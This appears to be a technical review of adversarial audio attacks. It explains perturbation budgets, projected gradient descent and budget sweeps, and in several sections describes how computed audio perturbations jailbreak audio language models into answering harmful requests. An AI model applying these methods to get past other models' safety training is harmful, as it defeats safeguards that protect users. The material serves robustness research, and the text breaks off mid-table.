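# Perturbation budgets and attack success in adversarial attacks on speech and audio models

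## What a perturbation budget is

An adversarial attack on an audio model adds a small, computed signal to a recording to make the model transcribe the wrong words, mistake one sound for another, or answer a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers call the added signal the perturbation. The perturbation budget is the limit they place on its size, usually written ε (epsilon). Research on these attacks began with programs that transcribe speech and has since moved on to language models that accept audio input.

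The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, while changing the model's output to one the attacker wants. A perturbation budget sets the maximum distance. Without one, the attack would be close to trivial, because the attacker could replace the recording with a different one. A budget makes most sense when the attack has to preserve a particular recording. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) point out in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* that an attacker who may author the whole recording has no original to stay close to, so a limit on distance rules out options for no good reason.

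### Recordings and the systems that take them in

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Speech research commonly uses 16,000 samples per second. An ordinary 16-bit file stores each sample as a whole number between -32,768 and 32,767. Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this integer scale in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, an early and much-cited attack on a speech recogniser. Many later studies first divide the samples by 32,768 so that they run from -1 to 1. Values of ε below use this second scale unless the integer scale is named.

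Some attacks target speech recognisers, which turn speech into text. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, and later studies use wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. Other attacks target sound classifiers, which attach a label such as "siren" or "gunshot" to a clip. Many classifiers, along with captioning and retrieval systems, reuse a public component called CLAP, which converts sounds and written descriptions into comparable lists of numbers. Torp and colleagues built their attacks against CLAP itself.

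The third kind, audio language models, take in sound, often with a written prompt, and answer in text or speech. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) attacked one such model, SALMONN-7B, which extracts one set of features suited to speech and another suited to other sounds, and feeds both to a language model along with the written prompt. Some models also take in video. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) altered only the soundtrack given to audio-video models such as Qwen 3 Omni and changed their answers to questions about the clips.

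### Kinds of attack

Write x for the original audio, or base recording, and δ for the perturbation. The model then receives

x′ = x + δ

where the addition runs sample by sample. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular output. Carlini and Wagner chose a phrase in advance and counted a success only when the transcript matched it exactly, with no misspelling. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, which is normally easier. Carlini and Wagner thought the untargeted version of little interest for speech, because turning "sentence" into "sentense" does an attacker hardly any good.

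A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse. It falls somewhere between a targeted and an untargeted attack. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) optimised their perturbations to make the model open by agreeing and restating the user's question, expecting that it would then continue to comply. But they counted any answer that was both unsafe and relevant to the question as a success.

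Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how the output would change if each audio sample changed slightly. Few real attackers have that much access to a commercial system, but NIST justifies studying white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids the need for this access by computing the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and playing the resulting audio to another. Torp and colleagues used a strict form of transfer attack, working only from public CLAP checkpoints and never querying the target systems.

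Most perturbations are made for a single recording, but a universal perturbation is one signal meant to work on many. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, computed one about nine seconds long and cut it, or padded it with zeros, to match the length of the speech they added it to. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a signal fixed in advance can exploit only what is true of recordings on average, whereas an attack computed on the finished utterance can exploit the peculiarities of that utterance, but only after the speaker has stopped talking. With audio language models, "universal" has a second sense. Gupta and colleagues left the written prompt empty while computing their perturbations, so that one altered recording would work beside many different harmful requests. That perturbation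 is universal over requests but still specific to its base recording.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. Many papers shorten it to ASR, which is unfortunate in this field, since the same letters stand for automatic speech recognition. The definition is simple, but each study has to decide what counts as an attempt and what counts as the outcome:

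| Study | Attempts counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Pairs of a recording and a chosen phrase | The transcript matches the phrase exactly |
| Neekhara and colleagues | Speech recordings | Character edits exceed half the length of the original transcript |
| Hussain and colleagues | Questions the model answered correctly before the attack | The answer becomes wrong |
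| Peri and colleagues | Spoken harmful questions the model handled safely before the attack | The answer is unsafe and relevant |

For transcripts and multiple-choice answers, a computer can determine by comparison whether an attack succeeded. For jailbreaks, a judge has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model; Peri and colleagues used Claude 2.1. Success rates for mistranscription and jailbreaks are therefore hardly comparable, even when both are 80 per cent.

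### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A perturbation for a ten-second clip is itself a list of 160,000 numbers, and a budget needs to boil that list down to one. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") takes the largest change to any single sample, ignoring its sign:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

A budget of ε under this norm means that no sample may move by more than ε in either direction. Carlini and Wagner took the convention over from image research, where it limits the change to any one pixel, and most audio work has kept it. The L2 norm adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root:

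‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)

Here N is the number of samples. The L2 norm increases with the total energy of the perturbation, so a limit on it allows a large change in one place if the changes elsewhere are small.

Neither norm refers to the loudness of the recording. A perturbation of a given size may vanish under a shout and dominate a whisper, so many studies report a ratio in place of a norm, or next to it. Peri and colleagues call it the signal-to-perturbation ratio:

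ratio in dB = 10 · log₁₀(Σxᵢ² / Σδᵢ²) = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

The ratio is measured in decibels, a logarithmic unit. A higher ratio means a quieter attack. At 0 dB the recording and the perturbation have equal energy, at 20 dB the recording has 100 times as much, and at 40 dB it has 10,000 times as much. Other papers call this ratio the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. Xie and colleagues use it as the budget and require at least 20 dB, arguing that limits on single samples match poorly with what people hear.

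A required ratio is an L2 budget in other clothes. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, make the conversion explicit. If the ratio must be at least s decibels, then

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−s/20)

One second of speech, sampled 16,000 times, with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 has an L2 norm of 0.05 × √16,000, or about 6.3. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared sample, a standard measure of signal strength. A 20 dB requirement leaves the attacker an L2 budget of about 0.63. The attacker could spread it evenly, changing every sample by 0.005, or in principle put all of it into one sample, changing that sample by 0.63. Actual perturbations fall between these extremes. At a fixed 20 dB, Xie and colleagues found average L∞ norms between 0.034 and 0.063, roughly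 ten times what an even spread would need for speech at the level assumed here. Studies that limit energy and studies that limit the largest change therefore constrain different things, even when their budgets look equivalent.

One more decibel figure is in circulation, and it causes confusion. Carlini and Wagner compare the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording, and write the perturbation first:

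dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

The result is negative because the perturbation is quieter than the original audio, and a more negative number means a quieter attack. Their first attack averaged -31 dB on this measure. Dropping the minus sign does not give a signal-to-perturbation ratio, because speech has peaks far above its average level, while a perturbation may stay near its peak almost all the time.

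### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to compute a perturbation within a budget is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that it is the strongest attack that relies only on gradients, and it has been the standard since. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to the desired one, and then repeatedly adjusts the perturbation to lower it.

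1. Start with a perturbation inside the budget, for instance all zeros.
2. Feed x + δ to the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every sample. This requires passing backwards through the whole system, including the stage that turns the waveform into frequencies.
3. Move every sample by a small fixed amount α, up or down, whichever lowers the loss.
4. Clip: wherever a sample now lies more than ε from its original value, put it back at exactly ε away. Clip again, if need be, to keep the audio between -1 and 1.
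5. Repeat until the attack succeeds or the allotted number of rounds runs out.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

where ∇L is the gradient and "sign" keeps only its direction for each sample. Suppose a sample starts at 0.3000, with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.0004. If the gradient keeps favouring an increase, the sample goes to 0.3004, then to 0.3008, then to 0.3012, which is too far, and the clip returns it to 0.3010. There it stays until the gradient changes direction. The same thing happens to all the other samples at once.

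The sign of the gradient is the right choice under an L∞ budget, even though it discards how much each sample matters. This budget limits the change to each sample separately, so for a small step the loss falls fastest when every sample moves by the full amount. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so it is more effective to make larger changes to the samples that matter more. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) sets out the different steps and projections for the two norms. In the L2 version, which Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues use, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation by a single factor whenever its norm exceeds the budget.

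An attack's search can fail at a given ε even when a working perturbation exists within that budget. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that strong attacks on image classifiers may need thousands of iterations to estimate a model's robustness accurately. A low success rate may therefore reflect a short search as much as a tight budget.

The other feature is that the clip in step 4 may have no effect. A limit is binding if the attack would exceed it when allowed to, and slack if the attack never reaches it. Peri and colleagues left this step out because their attacks succeeded with perturbations so quiet that a constraint would have made no difference. They moved each sample by 0.00001 per round for at most 100 rounds, so no sample could change by more than 0.001 on the -1 to 1 scale. A budget of 0.001 or more would therefore have changed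 none of their results. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues instead scaled each perturbation up after the last round until it used the whole budget. In their experiments, a budget of 20 dB describes the attack that the model received (apart from any final clipping to the valid range), whereas in many others the budget is only an upper limit.

Some attacks don't start from a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner searched for any perturbation that produced the chosen phrase, then repeatedly lowered the permitted loudness and searched again until the search failed. Because of this procedure and the weakness of the target, every attempt succeeded, so the informative number was the loudness they ended with. In a budget sweep, the experimenter instead fixes several values of ε, runs the same attack at each, and measures the success rate.

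### Converting between scales

Suppose that a perturbation changes every sample by the full ε, and that the recording has a root-mean-square level r. The number of samples then cancels out of the ratio, which becomes simply

ratio in dB = 20 · log₁₀(r / ε)

The table applies this to speech with r = 0.05. It includes the four budgets that Gupta and colleagues tried on SALMONN-7B and a larger one, 0.2.

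| ε | Largest change, in 16-bit steps | Perturbation energy relative to the speech | Signal-to-perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 6,554 | 16 times | about -12 dB |
| 0.1 | about 3,277 | 4 times | about -6 dB |
| 0.01 | about 328 | 1/25 | about 14 dB |
| 0.001 | about 33 | 1/2,500 | about 34 dB |
| 0.0001 | about 3 | 1/250,000 | about 54 dB |

An attacker who uses the whole 0.1 budget at the top of the table adds more energy than the speech contains, so the perturbation is not small. Each tenfold cut in ε lowers the maximum perturbation level by 20 dB, and each halving by about 6 dB.

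The ratios in the last column are the lowest possible for speech at that level, since a perturbation that leaves some samples short of the limit carries less energy. Random values spread evenly between -ε and ε, for instance, give ratios nearly 5 dB higher. Speech with twice the amplitude (r = 0.1) raises the ratio in every row by 6 dB, and speech with half the amplitude lowers it by 6 dB. Measured values agree reasonably well with these calculations. At ε = 0.001, Torp and colleagues report an average of 38.5 dB on one dataset and about 35 dB on another.

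The second column is ε multiplied by 32,768. One step of 16-bit audio, the smallest change that such a file can store, is about 0.00003 on the -1 to 1 scale, so a budget of 0.0001 is just over three steps. If the attacker saves the result as a 16-bit file, each sample can only keep its original value or move up or down by one, two or three steps, which gives seven possible values. If the budget is less than half a step, rounding removes the perturbation entirely.

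Dividing an integer-scale budget by 32,768 converts it to the normalized scale. Neekhara and colleagues use integer budgets from 100 to 400, or about 0.003 to 0.012. They report their budget of 200, about 0.006, as roughly -36 dB, using Carlini and Wagner's peak measure. For speech at a level of 0.05, the formula above gives the same budget a signal-to-perturbation ratio of only about 18 dB. Treating the two figures as the same quantity would misstate the perturbation's energy by a factor of around 60.

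Gupta and colleagues tested four perturbation budgets that span a factor of 1,000 in amplitude, or a million in energy. They found that stricter limits (smaller ε) did not generally weaken the jailbreak.

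## What theory predicts when the budget shrinks

That finding is surprising because an argument seems to rule it out. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and many more. The best available attack therefore cannot get worse when an attacker moves from ε = 0.0001 to ε = 0.1.

### The argument from nested budgets

Write B(ε) for the set of all perturbations that change no sample by more than ε. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, then B(ε₁) lies wholly inside B(ε₂). Let s(δ) be the success of a perturbation δ. For one recording and one goal it is 1 or 0. If the attacker plays the same altered recording beside many requests, it is the share of requests that the model answers. Then

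max s(δ) over B(ε₁) ≤ max s(δ) over B(ε₂)

because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the maximum over any part of it. Averaging over recordings preserves the inequality. The proof uses nothing about sound or neural networks, and it works equally well for an L2 budget or a required signal-to-perturbation ratio, provided that the recordings, the model and the goal stay fixed while ε changes.

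Each recording has a critical budget, the smallest at which some perturbation works, and the best possible success rate at ε is the share of recordings whose critical budget is ε or less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines robustness both as the worst loss an attacker can cause within a given budget and as the average or median size of the smallest perturbation that works. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), studies report one or the other, which makes them hard to compare. A full curve of success rate against budget gives both measures.

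The proof shows that attack success cannot fall as ε grows, though it may stay the same. If no recording has a critical budget between 0.0001 and 0.1, the success rate is constant across that range.

Applying this to an experiment requires three assumptions, one of which is that the attacker finds the best perturbation at every budget. Projected gradient descent does not guarantee this, because a larger budget allows more good perturbations but also gives the search more room to miss them. An attacker could fix this with little extra computation by including the best perturbation from each smaller budget among the candidates at larger ones.

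The argument also depends on the attack optimising success directly. Gupta and colleagues instead minimised a loss on 66 fixed derogatory sentences, then counted toxic answers to a separate set of prompts. A larger budget guarantees that the lowest achievable loss is no higher, but the perturbation with the lowest loss may not produce the most jailbreaks. Transfer attacks have the same gap, because the guarantee applies to the surrogate model, while the experimenter measures success on the target.

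Finally, the experimenter has to measure success without error. Two equally effective perturbations will often score differently on a limited set of prompts, and a judge may mislabel some answers.

*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) measured robustness without searching for attacks. It used exact reachability analysis, which computes every output a classifier could give for any input within the perturbation limit. As expected, the share of the 100 test sequences proved robust fell steadily as the permitted change grew. This analysis is hard to repeat on a large model such as SALMONN-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues described verification as often intractable even for modestly sized networks.

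### Why a tiny budget can be enough

Nested sets say nothing about where the critical budgets lie. The standard account of why they can be so low comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a linear model, which multiplies each of n samples by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A perturbation adds w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ to the score. Under an L∞ budget the attacker does best by moving every sample by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

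ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. Each contribution is minute, but they all push the same way, so the total grows with the number of samples while the largest change to any one sample stays at ε.

Random noise of the same amplitude shifts the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. If each sample moves up or down by ε at random, and the weights are all of size m, the typical shift is ε · m · √n. A two-second clip at 16,000 samples per second has n = 32,000. At ε = 0.0001, the computed perturbation shifts the score by 3.2m and the random one by about 0.018m. The ratio is √32,000, or about 179, so random noise would have to be 45 dB louder to have the same typical effect.

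Under an L∞ budget, the attacker's advantage over random noise is largest when all the weights are the same size. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved in *Robustness of Classifiers to Uniform ℓp and Gaussian Noise* (2018) that this advantage depends, up to constant factors, on the sum of the absolute weights divided by their L2 norm. This ratio is about 0.8√n for randomly drawn weights, or 143 for the two-second clip. It is 1 for a model that uses only one audio sample, so computing the perturbation gains the attacker almost nothing. Under an L2 budget, the advantage is of order √n regardless of the weights, as *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had shown.

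In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues also found random noise to be weak. Their attack made a network misclassify 89.4 per cent of altered images. Training on images with random changes of the same maximum size lowered the error only to 86.2 per cent, while training on computed perturbations lowered it to 17.9 per cent.

Growth in proportion to n is too pessimistic for real networks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that a unit with more inputs normally starts with smaller weights, which keeps the scale of its output steady. Typical weights shrink like 1/√n. Putting m = 1/√n into the formula gives a largest shift of ε√n, while the shift from random noise no longer grows with n. The 179-fold advantage remains, but making a clip four times as long only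 doubles the attacker's largest shift instead of quadrupling it.

The √n rule has been proved for a broad class of networks before training, but the evidence for trained networks is experimental. When small photographs were enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels per side and a network was trained at each size, vulnerability still grew roughly with √n. Training against attacks weakened this dependence and, when strong enough, removed it. The theorems cover plain feedforward networks, not the attention layers in speech models such as Whisper.

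Researchers disagree about how well a linear approximation describes a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly how image networks respond along a line and found more bends in the adversarial direction than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the size of the gradient predicts vulnerability closely. These findings can both be right, because a response with many small bends may still have a steady average slope, which is what the attacker exploits. But the formula then gives only an order of magnitude, and it becomes less reliable as ε grows and the perturbed input moves further from where the attacker measured the gradient.

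The most thorough test of the dimension effect is in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which compares 192 image classifiers trained on the same pictures at four resolutions. Between 64 and 400 pixels per side, the mean squared change needed for 90 per cent success fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. The number of pixels rises 39-fold over that range, so the √n rule predicts a 39-fold fall. The smaller falls are unsurprising, since these figures describe the most robust model at each resolution and nearly all of those models had been trained to resist attacks.

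The same study undermines a rival explanation, that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions because almost every point lies close to a boundary between classes. Several proofs support this explanation, but they assume that each class spreads fairly evenly through the space of possible inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that real image classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. They showed that one of the best-known bounds then predicts nothing. They leave open whether adversarial examples arise from geometry and data or from the design of the networks.

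These measurements all come from images. Carlini and colleagues call audio the domain most similar to images because both have many nearly continuous inputs. The effect therefore probably carries over to audio, though perhaps at a different rate.

Even in high dimension, the shift in the linear formula is proportional to ε, so cutting ε by a factor of 1,000 cuts the shift by the same factor. If an attack needs a shift of T, its critical budget is T/(m·n). A large n can push that value below the smallest budget tested, which would explain why attack success stays level as the budget shrinks, but not why a smaller budget would do better than a larger one.

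### How many perturbations a tiny budget leaves

A different line of reasoning counts the perturbations. The seven values that ε = 0.0001 leaves each sample of a 16-bit recording amount to log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits of choice, and 16,000 such choices per second give about 45,000 bits. The same calculation for larger budgets gives:

| ε | Values per sample | Bits of choice per second |
|---|---|---|
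| 0.1 | 6,553 | about 203,000 |
| 0.01 | 655 | about 150,000 |
| 0.001 | 65 | about 96,000 |
| 0.0001 | 7 | about 45,000 |

A thousandfold cut in amplitude leaves the attacker with 22 per cent of the bits because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of ε. In a linear model, by contrast, the shift is proportional to ε.

By the standards of written language, 45,000 bits is a lot. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so a twenty-token instruction needs roughly 300. Computed perturbations use bits far less efficiently than plain text does. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested text models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that fixing one bit of output took between 16 and 25 bits of input. At that rate, one second of audio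 at the tightest budget could control more than a hundred output tokens exactly, and a jailbreak rarely needs that much control. But Fort's attacker changed the model's internal activations directly, with no limit on the size of the changes. An attacker who can make only small changes to a waveform may need many more bits of input for each bit of output.

The count is only an upper limit on how many distinct inputs the attacker can submit, and therefore on how many distinct outputs those inputs could produce. It may be that none of the inputs works as an attack. For example, a model that rounded its input to 8 bits might treat nearly all of them alike.

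There are even systems for which every one of them provably fails. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) protects a recogniser by adding fresh random noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a recording and combining the transcripts. Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, give a transcript close to some reference sentence. Then most noisy copies will still do so after any perturbation whose L2 norm is below

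R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.023. A two-second perturbation at ε = 0.0001 has an L2 norm of at most 0.0001 × √32,000, or about 0.018. The attacker has 7 to the power of 32,000 perturbations to choose from, and none of them can overturn the majority.

Gupta and colleagues were referring to the ceiling when they suggested that, at 16,000 samples per second, their strictest limits leave "enough leeway" to encode the provocative signal. They ended by asking how to find the minimum number of optimised bits, or the minimum L∞ size, that can carry an instruction capable of triggering a jailbreak. A perturbation can be small by one of these measures and large by the other. In some experiments, they placed an unconstrained 0.01-second snippet before the recording. Such a snippet has 160 samples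 and so at most 2,560 bits, but its L∞ norm can be as large as the format allows. A two-second perturbation at ε = 0.0001 can hold 35 times as many bits but is almost silent. Counting bits cannot determine either minimum, because both depend on how the model responds.

### When a flat curve signals a failed search

Since the best attack cannot get worse with a larger budget, researchers use the curve of success against budget to check whether an attack is any good. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied defences that seemed to stop attacks but had only made the gradient useless to the search. Two of its five warning signs concern the budget: success does not rise when the limit rises, and an attack with no limit fails to reach 100 per cent success. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year, seven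 relied on making the gradient useless, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly.

Carlini and colleagues made the check a standard recommendation. They advise plotting success against budget until success reaches 100 per cent. If success falls as the budget grows, they consider the attack "likely flawed". The logic is strongest for a fall because the perturbations that worked at the smaller budget are also allowed at the larger one, so the search must have missed some that work.

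An attack's search can fail for ordinary reasons. According to Carlini and colleagues, the number of rounds an attack needs generally grows in proportion to the budget. If the experimenter raises the budget but not the number of rounds, the budget may no longer constrain the perturbation, as would have happened in Peri and colleagues' attack, and the success curve flattens for a reason unrelated to the model. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that four widely used attack libraries had versions of projected gradient descent that returned the last perturbation they reached, even when an earlier one had worked. They propose checking the search directly, for example by testing whether the loss was still falling when the attack stopped.

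Direct checks matter because attack success can rise with the budget even when the attack searches poorly. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that shows none of the five signs of obfuscated gradients, although most of its apparent robustness comes from them. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports four defended models with a different gradient problem that the five tests also miss. On one of these models, the standard attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time within its budget and 100 per cent without a budget, a pattern that a sound attack could also produce.

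A flat curve suggests a failed search only where success is below 100%. If an attack already works on every recording at ε = 0.001, a larger budget cannot raise its success rate, so the advice that success should strictly increase with the budget does not apply.

Attack success against classifiers and speech recognisers can reach 100 per cent, because an attacker without a limit can replace the recording with a real siren, or with someone speaking the chosen phrase. Jailbreaks may have a lower ceiling, because a model may refuse some requests whatever audio accompanies them. Even a perfect attack would then level off at, say, 60 per cent. A plateau below 100 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of a bad search when the target is an audio language model than when it is a classifier. To test whether the search is the cause, researchers can run it at the largest budget with more rounds and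 several random starting points. If success rises, the original search was limiting it.

Saturation can explain why attack success stops rising as the budget grows, but not why it falls. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), a study of jailbreaks hidden in harmless-sounding audio, reports success rates of 87.0 per cent at ε = 0.2 and 65.2 per cent at ε = 0.3. If the 87.0 per cent figure is accurate, perturbations that successful were also available at ε = 0.3.

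## Budget sweeps on speech recognisers and audio classifiers

Success rarely falls like that when the target is a speech recogniser or a sound classifier, where nobody has to judge harm. In most sweeps, success rises with the budget and then levels off. The budget at which it rises depends heavily on the kind of attack. A perturbation fitted to one recording can work at levels far too quiet for a universal attack, or for one computed on a different model, to succeed.

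### Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

Carlini and Wagner lowered the limit after every success, so in their attack the budget is a result and not a setting. At each limit τ they minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ, t)  subject to  dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

where t is the chosen phrase, c sets how much the phrase counts against quietness, and τ caps the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording. The final level is an estimate of the recording's critical budget, and it can only err on the loud side, since a better search might have gone lower.

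The attack targeted ten wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings. All 1,000 attempts succeeded, with a mean perturbation of -31 dB. Ninety-five per cent of the perturbations fell between -45 and -15 dB, a range that spans a factor of about 32 in amplitude. This implies that the success rate would have risen from about 2.5 per cent under a fixed limit of -45 dB to about 97.5 per cent under a limit of -15 dB.

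Harder targets required louder perturbations. Each extra character in the target phrase raised the required perturbation by about 0.1 dB. Phrases at 50 characters per second, DeepSpeech's maximum output rate, required -18 dB on average. Making classical music transcribe as speech required -20 dB and four times as many rounds of search. Carlini and Wagner also tried a loss that ignores characters the model already transcribes as the attacker wants. This lowered the average perturbation from -31 to -38 dB, but the quieter attacks reliably fooled only a simple decoder that picks the most likely character at each time step.

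Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, applied a similar method to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They started at ε = 0.1 and cut the limit by 30 per cent after each success, at most eight times, so it could fall to about 0.006. The nine Whisper models each transcribed between 9 and 17 of the 17 test recordings as the sentence Olivier and Raj had chosen. The average signal-to-perturbation ratio of the successful attacks ranged from 26.6 dB on the largest model to 41.3 dB on the smallest English-only one. Because the search stopped after eight cuts, it may have missed quieter attacks on the weaker models. Olivier and Raj also say that they counted only attacks above 30 dB, yet two of their averages fall below that.

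An attacker who sees only transcripts can also search for the smallest perturbation that works. In *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, Biolková and Nguyen (2022) split each perturbation into a direction and a length. They increased the length along a given direction until the transcript changed, then searched for the shortest length that still changed it. They trained a small neural network to predict that length and used its gradient to propose better directions. After 5,000 queries per recording, the perturbations had an average L∞ norm of 0.028.

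In a plot of success against the number of queries for several budgets, about 100 queries were enough for a successful attack at ε = 0.1. A tighter budget can thus first increase the number of queries needed, and lower the success rate only if the attacker runs out of queries. The success criterion was lenient, because any change to the transcript counted, even one wrong word. At a fixed budget of 0.05, fewer attacks qualified when the criterion required a higher word error rate.

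The minimum perturbation needed for a successful attack can also be used to score defences. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* evaluates defences against targeted attacks mainly by the signal-to-noise ratio at which the attack succeeds, because a determined attacker usually succeeds eventually and the useful question is how much noise that takes.

### Sweeps before 2025

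Neekhara and colleagues published an early sweep for universal perturbations. Their procedure goes through 5,000 training recordings one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to garble a recording's transcript, the attacker adds a small change that does and clips the total to the limit. They then tested the finished perturbation on recordings not used in training, and on a second recogniser based on WaveNet, which has a different network design. The character error rate in the table is the number of character edits divided by the length of the original transcript, so it can exceed 1.

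| Limit in 16-bit steps (ε) | Peak relative to speech | Success, training recordings | Success, new recordings | Character error rate, new recordings | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.003) | -42 dB | 57.5% | 56.1% | 0.64 | not given |
| 150 (0.005) | -38 dB | 72.8% | 72.5% | 0.82 | 27.0% |
| 200 (0.006) | -36 dB | 83.3% | 80.5% | 0.95 | 31.2% |
| 300 (0.009) | -32 dB | 89.5% | 89.1% | 1.11 | 42.1% |
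| 400 (0.012) | -30 dB | 90.6% | 88.2% | 1.07 | 63.3% |

On new recordings, success against DeepSpeech rises by 33 percentage points as the perturbation limit increases from 100 to 300, then falls by less than one point at 400. Neekhara and colleagues write that success and error rate both increase with the limit, but this holds only up to 300. The fall is small enough to be chance, or it could reflect mild overfitting, since success on the training recordings still rose by a point. The stopping rule could also flatten the curve, because the procedure stops once success on a validation set reaches a chosen level, even if the limit would allow further gains. They don't report that level. Against WaveNet, the same perturbations gained 21 points between 300 and 400, so the plateau on DeepSpeech does not mean that louder perturbations stop helping in general.

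The attack needed surprisingly little training data. At a limit of 200, perturbations computed from 1,000 recordings succeeded on 80.47 per cent of new ones, the same figure that the main results give for 5,000. Either the other 4,000 recordings made no difference or one of the figures is wrong. The paper has at least one other discrepancy. For a limit of 100, the text gives a success rate of 65 per cent and the table gives 56 per cent.

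In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) attempted the harder task of finding one four-second signal that would make a recogniser output the same chosen text for any recording. They either added the signal to the speech or played it beforehand. They did not require it to be inaudible, so most of their experiments allowed the full 16-bit range. They attacked LAS recognisers, in which each output word can draw on any part of the recording, and RNN-T and CTC recognisers, which produce text in step with the audio.

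With an added signal and an empty transcript as the target, LAS failed on more than 99 per cent of recordings. RNN-T failed on 15 to 19 per cent and CTC on 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the test set. The perturbations for RNN-T and CTC reached the maximum amplitude, while the one for LAS was about 14 dB below it, so the limit constrained only the attacks on RNN-T and CTC. Recording length partly explains the difference in failure rates. The four-second signal left the rest of a longer recording untouched, and success against RNN-T dropped sharply beyond four seconds. In LAS, the attention settled on the perturbed opening and skipped the rest.

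In attacks on RNN-T, Lu and colleagues varied the limit only for the signal played before the speech. Success on the cleaner test set was 41 per cent at a limit of 32,768 steps (ε = 1), 29 per cent at 4,000 (ε = 0.12) and 3 per cent at 2,000 (ε = 0.06). The reported levels imply that the perturbation at the loosest limit peaked at only about 11,000 steps. Any limit between about 11,000 and 32,768 would have allowed the same perturbation, so the best success rate in that range would have been at least 41 per cent. A sweep confined to that range could have looked flat, although success depends strongly on the budget at lower limits.

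Olivier and Raj tested untargeted attacks on Whisper at two L2 budgets and two L∞ budgets, using 75 recordings and 200 steps of projected gradient descent. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Extra words can push it above 100 per cent. The table lists the error rates of the five multilingual models, from smallest to largest, under attack and, for comparison, under random noise as loud as the speech.

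| Whisper model | No attack | Random noise, 0 dB | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB | Attack at ε = 0.0015 | Attack at ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% | 104% | 107% |
| base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 96.7% | 102% |
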